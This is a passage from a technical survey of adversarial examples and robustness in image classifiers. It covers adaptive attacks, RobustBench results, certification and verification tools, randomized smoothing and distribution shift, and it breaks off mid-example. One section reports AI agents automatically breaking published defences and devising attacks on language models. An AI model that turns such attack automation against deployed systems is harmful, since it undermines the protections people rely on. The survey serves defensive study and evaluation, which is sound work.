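If designers adjust a defence until the standard attacks fail, those attacks have served as training data. Their failure is then as weak as evidence about new attacks as a low training error is about new examples. The evaluation therefore has to end with an adaptive attack, which someone designs after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues compare this to using a held-out test set.

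They also recommend combining attacks image by image. If one attack fools the classifier on half the images and a second fools it on the other half, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both reduces accuracy to zero.

Designers took up the advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then broke all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, though nearly all of these had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Most were no more robust than a baseline without the defence.

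The thirteen defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate what share of all defences would fail. But they weren't chosen according to whether the attacks succeeded. All but one of the teams that designed them replied, and every team that replied agreed that the attacks worked.

The new attacks needed no new techniques, and all were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Often the designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had given the attack the wrong goal. For example, suppose one altered image gets a probability of 40% for the right label and 20% for each of three wrong ones, while another gets 45% for the right label and 55% for a single wrong one. The usual loss is higher for the first image (0.92 against 0.80), so an attack that maximises this loss perfectly would choose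 the first, even though only the second is misclassified.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A fixed set of varied attacks can still catch many mistakes. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, runs four. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and maximise different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth makes random changes to square patches and uses no gradient, so it can succeed where the gradient is hidden. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to this variety and to the lack of settings for users to choose. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated testing, recounts that when Croce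 and Hein tested more than fifty published models, robust accuracy was often over ten percentage points below the original figure.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts which kinds of model may enter, to keep out defences that merely disable gradients. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares its entries with ordinary models. The most robust ones, as of July 2026, were these:

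| Images | Limit on the change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 per colour value | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

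Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 45.8% to 75.28% under the limit that Mądry and colleagues used. All four records date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard, so the lack of later records may partly reflect a lack of submissions.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues hold the records with *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a step to adversarially trained networks. When an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the step replaces it with that average. This discards small variations that an attacker might exploit, and it raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28%. It also makes the gradient zero for those values, and zero gradients made several earlier defences look stronger in tests than they were. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, so the gain may well be real, but 73.71% is the safer figure.

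### Attacks by AI agents

AI agents can now do part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought impossible to automate. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 came from 46 papers, as either the original research code or other people's versions of it, and 24 were simplified versions written for a self-study course. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

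In March 2025 the best agent on the research code broke 21% of those defences, and the best agent on the simplified versions broke 75%. In the version of their paper published at the ICML conference that year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that several agents together broke 37% of the defences in the research code and 87% of the simplified versions.

The defences that survived may not be robust. In the first round, no model broke any of the sixteen that used an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. The successes also call for some caution, because the researchers may have run a defence with poor settings, and people had already published attacks on some of the defences.

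Agents have improved considerably since then. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than thirty existing methods. If this carries over to image classifiers, designers could have agents build an adaptive attack against each new defence with little effort, and weak defences would fail before publication.

### More computing power and more data

CIFAR-10 is a toy problem by current standards, and ordinary networks have nearly solved it. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether robust accuracy was low simply because nobody had trained on a large enough scale. They used adversarial training on networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters (the adjustable weights) and on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results. For a given quality of synthetic image, it has this form:

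loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E stays the same.

The formula helped Bartoldson and colleagues use computing power more efficiently than earlier record holders, who had used networks and training sets of mismatched sizes. Bartoldson and colleagues equalled the previous record with 20% less training computation. They then trained a larger network on 300 million synthetic images and reached about 74%, three points above the old record.

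Extrapolated further, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Even with unlimited data, getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. The 74% network took a little over 10^21, so reaching 90% would take nearly a billion times as much computation. This estimate assumes that training methods stay the same and that the formula holds far beyond the range of the experiments. Better methods could change the estimate a great deal, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for them.

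*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average success rate of attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters, across many kinds of network and whatever the training method. That average covers random noise, masks placed over the image and ordinary corruptions such as blur. Random noise had little effect even on the small networks of 2013. The result suggests that larger networks cope better with degraded images, but it doesn't show that they withstand somebody searching for the worst change.

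### The cost in accuracy

Every record holder on RobustBench labels unaltered images less accurately than the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-10, the record holder under the 8/255 limit mislabels 6.4% of unaltered images, while the best ordinary model mislabels 0.5%. Choosing the robust model therefore means accepting nearly thirteen times as many errors on these images.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that making a classifier robust to attack can unavoidably reduce its accuracy on unaltered inputs. A simplified version of their argument uses an artificial problem with one strong cue and 400 weak ones. The strong cue points to the right class 95% of the time, and the attacker can't change it. Each weak cue averages +0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak cues averages +80 or −80 with a standard deviation of 20, so its sign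 is wrong only about three times in 100,000. But an attacker who can shift each weak cue by 0.4 can make those of one class look exactly like those of the other.

A classifier that uses only the strong cue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. Suppose we want 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs. The strong cue is wrong in 5% of cases and the classifier may err in only 1%, so it has to follow the weak cues at least 80% of the time when the two kinds disagree. An attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95% of cases, where the strong cue is right. The classifier will then be wrong at least 80% of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

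The proof is sound, but it applies only to data of this kind. Photographs may be partly like this, since Ilyas and colleagues found fragile features in them that help predict the label. But people label photographs accurately without being fooled by tiny changes, which suggests that accuracy doesn't require fragile features.

Results since 2017 show that much of the early loss in clean accuracy was avoidable. The best robust CIFAR-10 network in 2017 had 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy, and today's best is higher on both. On ImageNet, according to Bunzel's figures, the average robust model published in 2019 was 25 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model of the time. By 2024 the gap was under 14 points.

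Some of the remaining gap exists because robust models use older network designs. When Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, the average gap ranged from 3.5 points for Euclidean changes on CIFAR-10 to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. In two of the four settings, the robust model that did best against its ordinary counterpart beat it by about 0.4 points. These comparisons may understate the gap. About half the matches are approximate, and many of the ordinary scores come from older papers, whereas recent robust networks were trained on millions of synthetic images. An ordinary network trained on the same images might score higher than the ordinary models in the comparison.

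### Other kinds of change

Adversarial training rewards a network only for withstanding the changes in its perturbation set. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them by 8 levels gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.7 on a 0-to-1 colour scale, well above the limit of 0.5 used in the Euclidean test. Changing a single value by 127 levels stays just within that limit but is about 16 times what the 8-level limit allows. Training against either kind of change therefore includes few examples of the other.

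Athalye and colleagues note that training only against bounded changes to each pixel gives limited robustness under other measures of distance. Such training can also fail against slightly larger changes of the same kind. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3, and it stayed accurate up to that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after. The best MNIST defence of 2018 also failed against the altered backgrounds that Gilmer and colleagues tried.

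MultiRobustBench tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack. In the worst case among these attacks, every model did worse than random guessing. An attacker who can choose among nine methods needs only one to work, so a model's robust accuracy against a single kind of change can be a poor guide to how well it withstands such an attacker.

Engineers can include more kinds of change in training, or they can keep training as new attacks appear, which Dai and colleagues have proposed, according to *Auto-ART*. Either way, somebody has to imagine or observe a change before the network can train on it, so adversarial training deals only with what Dietterich calls known unknowns.

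### Two assessments of the field

Nicholas Carlini co-wrote most of the papers that broke these defences. He and his colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective, and say such defences are usually much easier to break than traditional security systems. Breaking one no longer counts as a research contribution, so attack papers now tend to break eight or more at a time. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no satisfactory defence for current systems that handle both images and text. According to the paper, adversarial training works, but it scales poorly, reduces accuracy and doesn't carry over to other threat models.

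Researchers did learn how to test defences. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the demand for adaptive attacks with greatly reducing the number of weak defences that attract attention. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Carlini co-wrote, judges that adaptive testing of defences for language models is worse than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier.

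Bartoldson and colleagues give the field more credit, because they think RobustBench understates how well its best networks perform. They showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their 74% network, and estimated that people would mislabel about 10% of all such images. In those cases the attack had changed what the picture seemed to show, so that a horse, for example, no longer looked like one, but RobustBench still counted "horse" as the only right answer. If people would score about 90%, the current record of 75.28% is five-sixths of the human level. However, the study was small, and the attack was designed to fool the network, so people might score lower on images designed to fool people.

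## Testing a classifier and proving it robust

A stronger attack than AutoAttack could lower the record robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10, and no number of failed attacks can rule that out. Goodfellow and Papernot argued in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) that all testing has this weakness. Finding n inputs that make a classifier fail shows that at least n such inputs exist, but security requires an upper bound on their number. They concluded that engineers would have to verify classifiers, which means giving a compelling argument that a classifier will behave well across a very broad range of circumstances.

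### Lower and upper bounds

The claim about testing is true of attacks, which search for failures and may miss some, but not of a test that covers every possible input. Such a test is feasible for the five-word spam filter but not for images.

Random sampling can also give an upper bound, but on the error rate rather than the number of errors. Goodfellow and Papernot acknowledge this, but say that the guarantees of statistical learning theory are often too conservative for engineers to use. That objection is weak for Hoeffding's bound on a held-out test set, which adds only about one percentage point to the measured error rate with 10,000 examples. A better objection is that the bound only covers inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test set, and an attacker can choose other inputs.

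Suppose engineers take one handwritten digit from MNIST and let each of its 784 pixels go up one brightness level, down one, or stay the same. This gives 3^784 versions, or about 10^374. If they test 10,000 versions chosen at random and the classifier labels them all correctly, they can say with 95% confidence that it mislabels at most 0.03% of the versions. But that could be more than 10^370 images, and an attacker needs only one, which they can search for by following the gradient instead of sampling at random.

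Sampling is still useful for whatever the attacker doesn't choose. If attackers receive random images and can change them only within a limit, engineers can draw 10,000 images at random and check whether any allowed change to each one fools the classifier. Hoeffding's bound then applies to new images from the same source. However, this check requires a proof for each image, and the bound fails if attackers can also choose the image.

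A useful claim about security must usually set the upper bound on failures at zero, within the set of changes that the attacker can make, because one failing input is enough for an attacker.

In their article, Goodfellow and Papernot promote CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks, and write that high accuracy against one of these attacks "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". By their own reasoning, it shows only that the attack failed. A year later, Athalye and colleagues broke several defences that had passed their inventors' tests.

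### Certificates from interval arithmetic

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the classifier's answer. The earlier calculation was a simple certificate, showing that no two added words can bring the spam message's score below 0.3.

Interval arithmetic applies the same idea to ranges of numbers. Suppose a classifier computes the score 2a − b from two inputs and answers according to its sign. Both inputs are 0.5, so the score is 0.5, and an attacker may move each input by at most 0.1. Then 2a lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and b lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The score is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and at most 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. Both bounds are positive, so they certify that the attacker can't change the classifier's answer.

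If the attacker may move each input by 0.2, the same calculation gives a range from −0.1 to 1.1, and the certificate fails. The classifier is in fact vulnerable to this attacker, because the inputs a = 0.3 and b = 0.7 score −0.1.

With more than one layer, the certificate can fail even when no successful change exists. Consider a small network with two hidden units. Each unit applies a ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero and is common in deep networks.

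h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.7

At a = b = 0.5 the score is 0.3. If each input can move by 0.1, h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.2. Interval arithmetic puts the lowest possible score at 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.1, and because this bound is negative, it doesn't certify the classification. But h₁ equals 0.8 only when both inputs are 0.4, and h₂ equals 0.2 only when a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. No input meets both conditions, and the actual lowest score over the allowed inputs is 0.1.

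Interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they varied independently, although both depend on the same inputs. In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, so the bounds usually get looser with depth.

### Exact verification

Splitting the problem into cases removes the slack. In the small network, a + b is always at least 0.8, so the first unit always equals a + b. If a is at least b, the second unit equals a − b and the score is 2b − 0.7, which is at least 0.1. If a is less than b, the second unit is zero and the score is a + b − 0.7, which is also at least 0.1. The score is positive in both cases, so the label can't change.

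This took two cases because only one unit could go either way. With n such units there may be 2^n cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, so any exact method will probably be very slow in the worst case. Their method, also called Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting. It searches for an input that violates the property, and represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The two variables can temporarily break the ReLU relation. The method fixes these mismatches one at a time and splits into cases only when it has to.

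Katz and colleagues used Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2^300, or about 10^90, cases to check. Earlier tools had handled a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Among other things, they proved that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

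Two years later, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that exact methods could handle at most about 100,000 units, and only in networks whose training had restricted what they could learn. Verification tools have improved since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results of an annual competition in which tools must prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 of them, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

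The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It bounds each unit with linear formulas, which keep some of the information that plain ranges lose, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are still too loose. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved by the winner | Counterexamples found by the winner |
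| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, mostly with weights of +1 or −1 | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet photos) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for the largest network, though in some of them the attacker could change only one pixel. It failed on 77 problems for transformers with two or three layers, where the attacker could change each colour value by just one level. (The designers of that benchmark had removed the images that were easy to certify, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher.)

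A deliberately simple entrant, SuperSimple, shows how much the splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples with PGD, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds alone, without splitting. It proved 54 of the ACAS Xu properties, while the winner proved 139.

SuperSimple also shows that testing can miss errors. In one set of 60 problems with hidden counterexamples, PGD found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. The designers chose counterexamples that standard attacks like PGD would struggle to find, so this doesn't show how often PGD misses errors in ordinary networks.

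Verification tools have bugs too, and a false proof is harder to expose than a false counterexample, which anyone can run. The competition mostly catches false proofs when another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, came tenth overall but reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. It may handle transformers well, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may fail to reveal tools that report false proofs, because they removed most images with adversarial examples.

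Another entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. These answers are test results, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner and colleagues record two penalties for the tool. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a program can behave differently from the proved network very close to the boundary. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that others can check.

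### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides certificates without analysing the network at all. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced it as a provable defence, Li and colleagues then strengthened the guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues proved a still stronger one. The method turns a network into a new, "smoothed" classifier, which adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with a probability of at least p, and p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change with a Euclidean length below

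R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, a normally distributed quantity has a 99% chance of being less than 2.33 standard deviations above its average, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With noise of σ = 0.5 and a probability of at least 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst network that could have produced such a vote. An attacker who changes the image moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. This does the most damage if the network's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. The centre then starts 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. A change of length 1 moves it two standard deviations closer, leaving it 0.33 away, and the probability of the winning label falls from 99% to about 63%, which is still a majority. The probability reaches 50% at a length of 1.16, and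 any other network with the same vote would keep its majority at least that far. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

Since nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, they estimate it:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that label comes up.
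3. Calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

For instance, if 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the label "dog", the lower bound is about 0.990 and the radius is about 1.16. The second step needs new copies for the same reason that a test set must be separate from the training data.

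Random sampling works for the smoothed classifier because the classifier's answer depends on the whole cloud of noisy points around an image, so a few bad points don't change it. Sampling is almost useless for showing that an ordinary classifier is robust, because an attacker needs only one bad point near the image and a random sample is likely to miss it.

The method works with networks of any size, and in 2019 it was the only one that could certify full-size ImageNet photographs. The results from that year show what it cost:

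| Certified radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on unaltered photos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A larger radius needs more noise, and noise hides details that the network needs. The radii are also small when the change is spread over a whole image. A change of length 1 can turn one colour value from black to full brightness or change 1,000 values by 8 levels each. A photo of this size has 150,528 colour values, so even a radius of 1.16, spread evenly over all of them, allows less than one level each. Changing every value by 4 levels, the limit in RobustBench's ImageNet test, gives a length of about 6.

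Certifying one photo took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It instead trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at nearly ten times the speed.

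Labelling a photo without certifying it needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per photo, but it declined to answer for 12% of ordinary photos because the vote was too close. An attacker can look for a change that splits the vote almost evenly. Within the certified radius, such a change can't produce a wrong majority, but it can often stop the classifier from answering.

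### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and with a certificate. It bounds robust accuracy from below, while attacks bound it from above. Ladner and colleagues include figures for networks trained to be easy to certify, which the benchmark's designer describes as state of the art. The designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each. Because it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample unless it runs out of time, the true robust accuracy lies within a known range:

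| Images and limit on the change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time | Range for robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5–36.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wider network | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.4–32.4% |

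At a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is 35.49%, while the best accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%. The two figures describe different networks. Loose bounds explain very little of the gap, because the certified network's robust accuracy can't be more than 36.8%. That network also mislabels 43% of unaltered photos, compared with 6.4% for the record holder on RobustBench. Training a network so that a tool can analyse it evidently makes it much less accurate. An engineer has to choose between a modest accuracy that is proven and a much higher one that a better attack might reduce.

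Attack results and certified accuracy are harder to compare when smoothing is used. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports robustness against attacks up to 30 percentage points above certified accuracy. It attributes the gap to using only 200 noisy copies per input. At 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote of 200 copies certifies a radius of only about 1.8σ, compared with 3.8σ for 100,000 copies. The paper also notes that its attack figure excludes inputs the classifier already got wrong, and that the attacks and the certificates use different measures of distance. Part of the gap therefore comes from these differences in measurement.

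### Inputs outside the certificate

A certificate covers a chosen neighbourhood of a chosen input. In the argument about the stonefly photo, it proves the fourth premise, that the classifier gives all sufficiently similar photos the same label. Somebody still has to check that the original label was right and that photos this similar show the same insect.

An input can have a certificate even if the classifier labels it wrongly. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave every image the same label, so every image would be certified against any change. Certified accuracy therefore counts a certified input only if the classifier labels it correctly, so it depends on test labels just as ordinary accuracy does.

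Engineers can also compute certificates for new inputs. If the classifier labels a photo "mayfly" with a certified radius of 1.16, an attacker cannot have produced that photo by making a change smaller than 1.16 to one the classifier labels "stonefly". But a larger change may have moved a stonefly photo deep enough into the mayfly region that the altered photo also gets a certificate.

Goodfellow and Papernot call the neighbourhoods somewhat arbitrary, and explain that researchers keep them small so that everyone agrees the right answer is the same throughout each one. In one of the competition's benchmarks, on indoor robots, the certificates cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

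Another benchmark shows the difficulty for text. Its designers took sentences that a chatbot has to recognise, such as questions about whether it is a robot, and generated misspelt and reworded versions of each. A language model turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box containing all the lists for each sentence. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving that the classifier was right throughout the box in 418 and finding an error in the other 662. A proof covers only the box, so it may miss rewordings that nobody generated, and an error found inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

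Goodfellow and Papernot's other concern is that nobody can list all the inputs around which a classifier should behave well. This is less of a problem for ACAS Xu, because its networks take only five numbers as input, each with a clear meaning. Engineers can't describe every photo of a stonefly as a range of numbers, but they can describe "the other aircraft is far away" that way. They can then prove a property for the whole range, including situations that nobody has tried.

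*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) includes guarantees for arbitrary test inputs, without restricting them to a neighbourhood, but the classifier must be allowed to reject some of them.

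## Inputs unlike the training data: natural shift, new classes and abstention

An input can lie far from every tested or certified example for several reasons. It may show a familiar class under new conditions, such as a stonefly photographed through muddy water. It may belong to a class missing from the training data, such as leaves. Or an attacker may have chosen it, with no limit on how far it departs from ordinary inputs. Ideally, a classifier would recognise the stonefly and decline to label the leaf. For the attacker's input, either a correct label or no label would be safe.

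### Familiar classes under new conditions

Conditions can change even when researchers try hard to keep them the same. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a second ImageNet test set of 10,000 photos, built by repeating the steps that produced the first. The team collected photos uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. The network with the highest accuracy on the original test set scored 82.9% there and 72.2% on ImageNetV2. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

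Chance can't explain this. The old test set has 50,000 photos, so Hoeffding's bound allows a margin of about 0.55 percentage points, and the best network's drop was nearly twenty times that. Overuse of the old test set is a more plausible suspect, since researchers had been tuning networks to it for years. But in that case the newest networks should have gained less on the new photos than on the old ones. In fact the scores followed a straight line:

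new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

For each point gained on the old test, networks gained slightly more than a point on the new one, and their ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest photos in their pool, the networks scored almost the same as on the original test. A detail of how people select photos can therefore affect scores as much as several years of progress in network design.

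ImageNet-C changes the conditions deliberately. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet test photos, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Some kinds are much harder than others, so they divide a network's errors by AlexNet's:

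corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) ÷ (the same sum for AlexNet)

The final score is the average over the 15 kinds, times 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, scored 76.7.

A lower corruption error may only reflect fewer errors overall, rather than progress in coping with damage. Suppose one network mislabels 44% of clean photos and 80% of damaged ones, while a newer network mislabels 24% and 61%. The newer one's corruption error is 61/80, or 76%. Yet damage adds 37 percentage points to its error rate and 36 to the older one's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found roughly this pattern between AlexNet and ResNet. The newer networks recognised objects better, but damage raised their error rates by about as much as before.

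In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from unaltered photos that networks get wrong. For the dragonfly class, they started with 81,413 photos, discarded every one that either of two ResNet-50 networks recognised, limited how often the same confusion could appear, and picked 80 by hand. The full set has 7,500 photos from 200 classes, which they chose so that confusing one with another would be a glaring mistake. One network called a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, though the photo showed no pumpkin.

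The researchers kept these photos because ResNet-50 misclassified them. Surprisingly, other networks failed on them too. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, got only about 2% right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get over 90% of normal photos from the same classes right. Different networks can therefore fail on the same inputs, which helps an attacker who is free to submit any picture. The 2% doesn't estimate accuracy in everyday use, because the researchers discarded the photos that ResNet-50 classified correctly.

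Scores on all three tests have since risen a great deal. The recent figures below come from *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces an image encoder of that name and compares it with competing encoders. For each encoder, the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its output, using ImageNet's training photos.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
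| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | – | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | – | Near zero by design | 76.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 84.6% | 30.0 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 89.0% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 86.9% | 19.6 |

DINOv3 scores about three points higher on ImageNetV2 than Recht and colleagues' fitted line for older networks would predict (about 78%). Its accuracy is still seven points lower than on the original ImageNet photos, although researchers meant the new photos to be equivalent.

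These encoders were trained on far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, so photos like those in ImageNet-A may no longer be unusual for them. Smaller networks still score poorly. *Later Is Better* (2026), a paper on making image networks faster, reports ImageNet-A scores of 49.7% for a mid-sized network and 18.7% for DeiT-S, a small network trained only on ImageNet. Much of the improvement may therefore come from widening the training distribution, which is a good remedy but leaves open how networks handle inputs outside the wider distribution.

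Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large vision encoders from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, such as compression and changes in brightness, and found them generally not robust. They mainly measured how far an edit moves the encoder's output, which doesn't necessarily change the predicted label, but they also found that classification accuracy fell.

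### Whether robustness to small attacks carries over

Most of the evidence suggests that training a network to withstand worst-case small changes to an image does little to help it handle natural changes such as fog. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial training hardly improved accuracy on ImageNet-A. That makes sense, because a photograph of a dragonfly in an odd pose differs from other dragonfly photographs by much more than a small change to each pixel.

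Hendrycks and Dietterich report an exception in adversarial logit pairing, a defence that trained a network to give similar raw scores to a photo and its attacked copy. Other researchers soon defeated it by running PGD for more steps, but it still made networks substantially steadier on ImageNet-P, a companion test that measures how often the network's answer changes as a picture gradually slides, tilts or brightens.

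Robustness to ordinary changes doesn't show that a classifier is robust to adversarial ones either. The small networks of 2013 handled random noise better than adversarial changes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) argues that earlier comparisons covered too few kinds of ordinary change. It added rotations, shifts and partly hidden objects, and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent, so engineers who need both have to test for each.

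### Classes never seen in training

An insect classifier given a picture of a leaf can at best spread its probabilities evenly, so that a user can see the prediction is uncertain. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed how badly networks do this. They began with random images, kept those to which a network gave the highest confidence for some label, altered them at random, and repeated the process. For a digit classifier, this soon produced images that looked like television static, which the network classified as particular digits with over 99.99% confidence. For an ImageNet network, a version of the method that produced regular patterns reached a median confidence of about 88%, though few of the patterns resembled the objects named.

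They also added an extra label for such images and retrained the network. On ImageNet, this cut the network's median confidence on newly evolved images to about 12%. On digits, it hardly helped, and the search kept finding new images that fooled the retrained network.

Nguyen and his co-authors had to search for their images. In *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (2019), Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved that, for a common kind of network, moving far enough in almost any direction leads to inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. These networks are built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

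Start at some point and move along a straight line, with t measuring the distance. Each ReLU unit switches on or off only a limited number of times along the way. Beyond the last switch, the network is simply linear, so every label's score is a straight-line function of t. Suppose the two leading scores are

cat = 0.3t + 2

dog = 0.1t + 4

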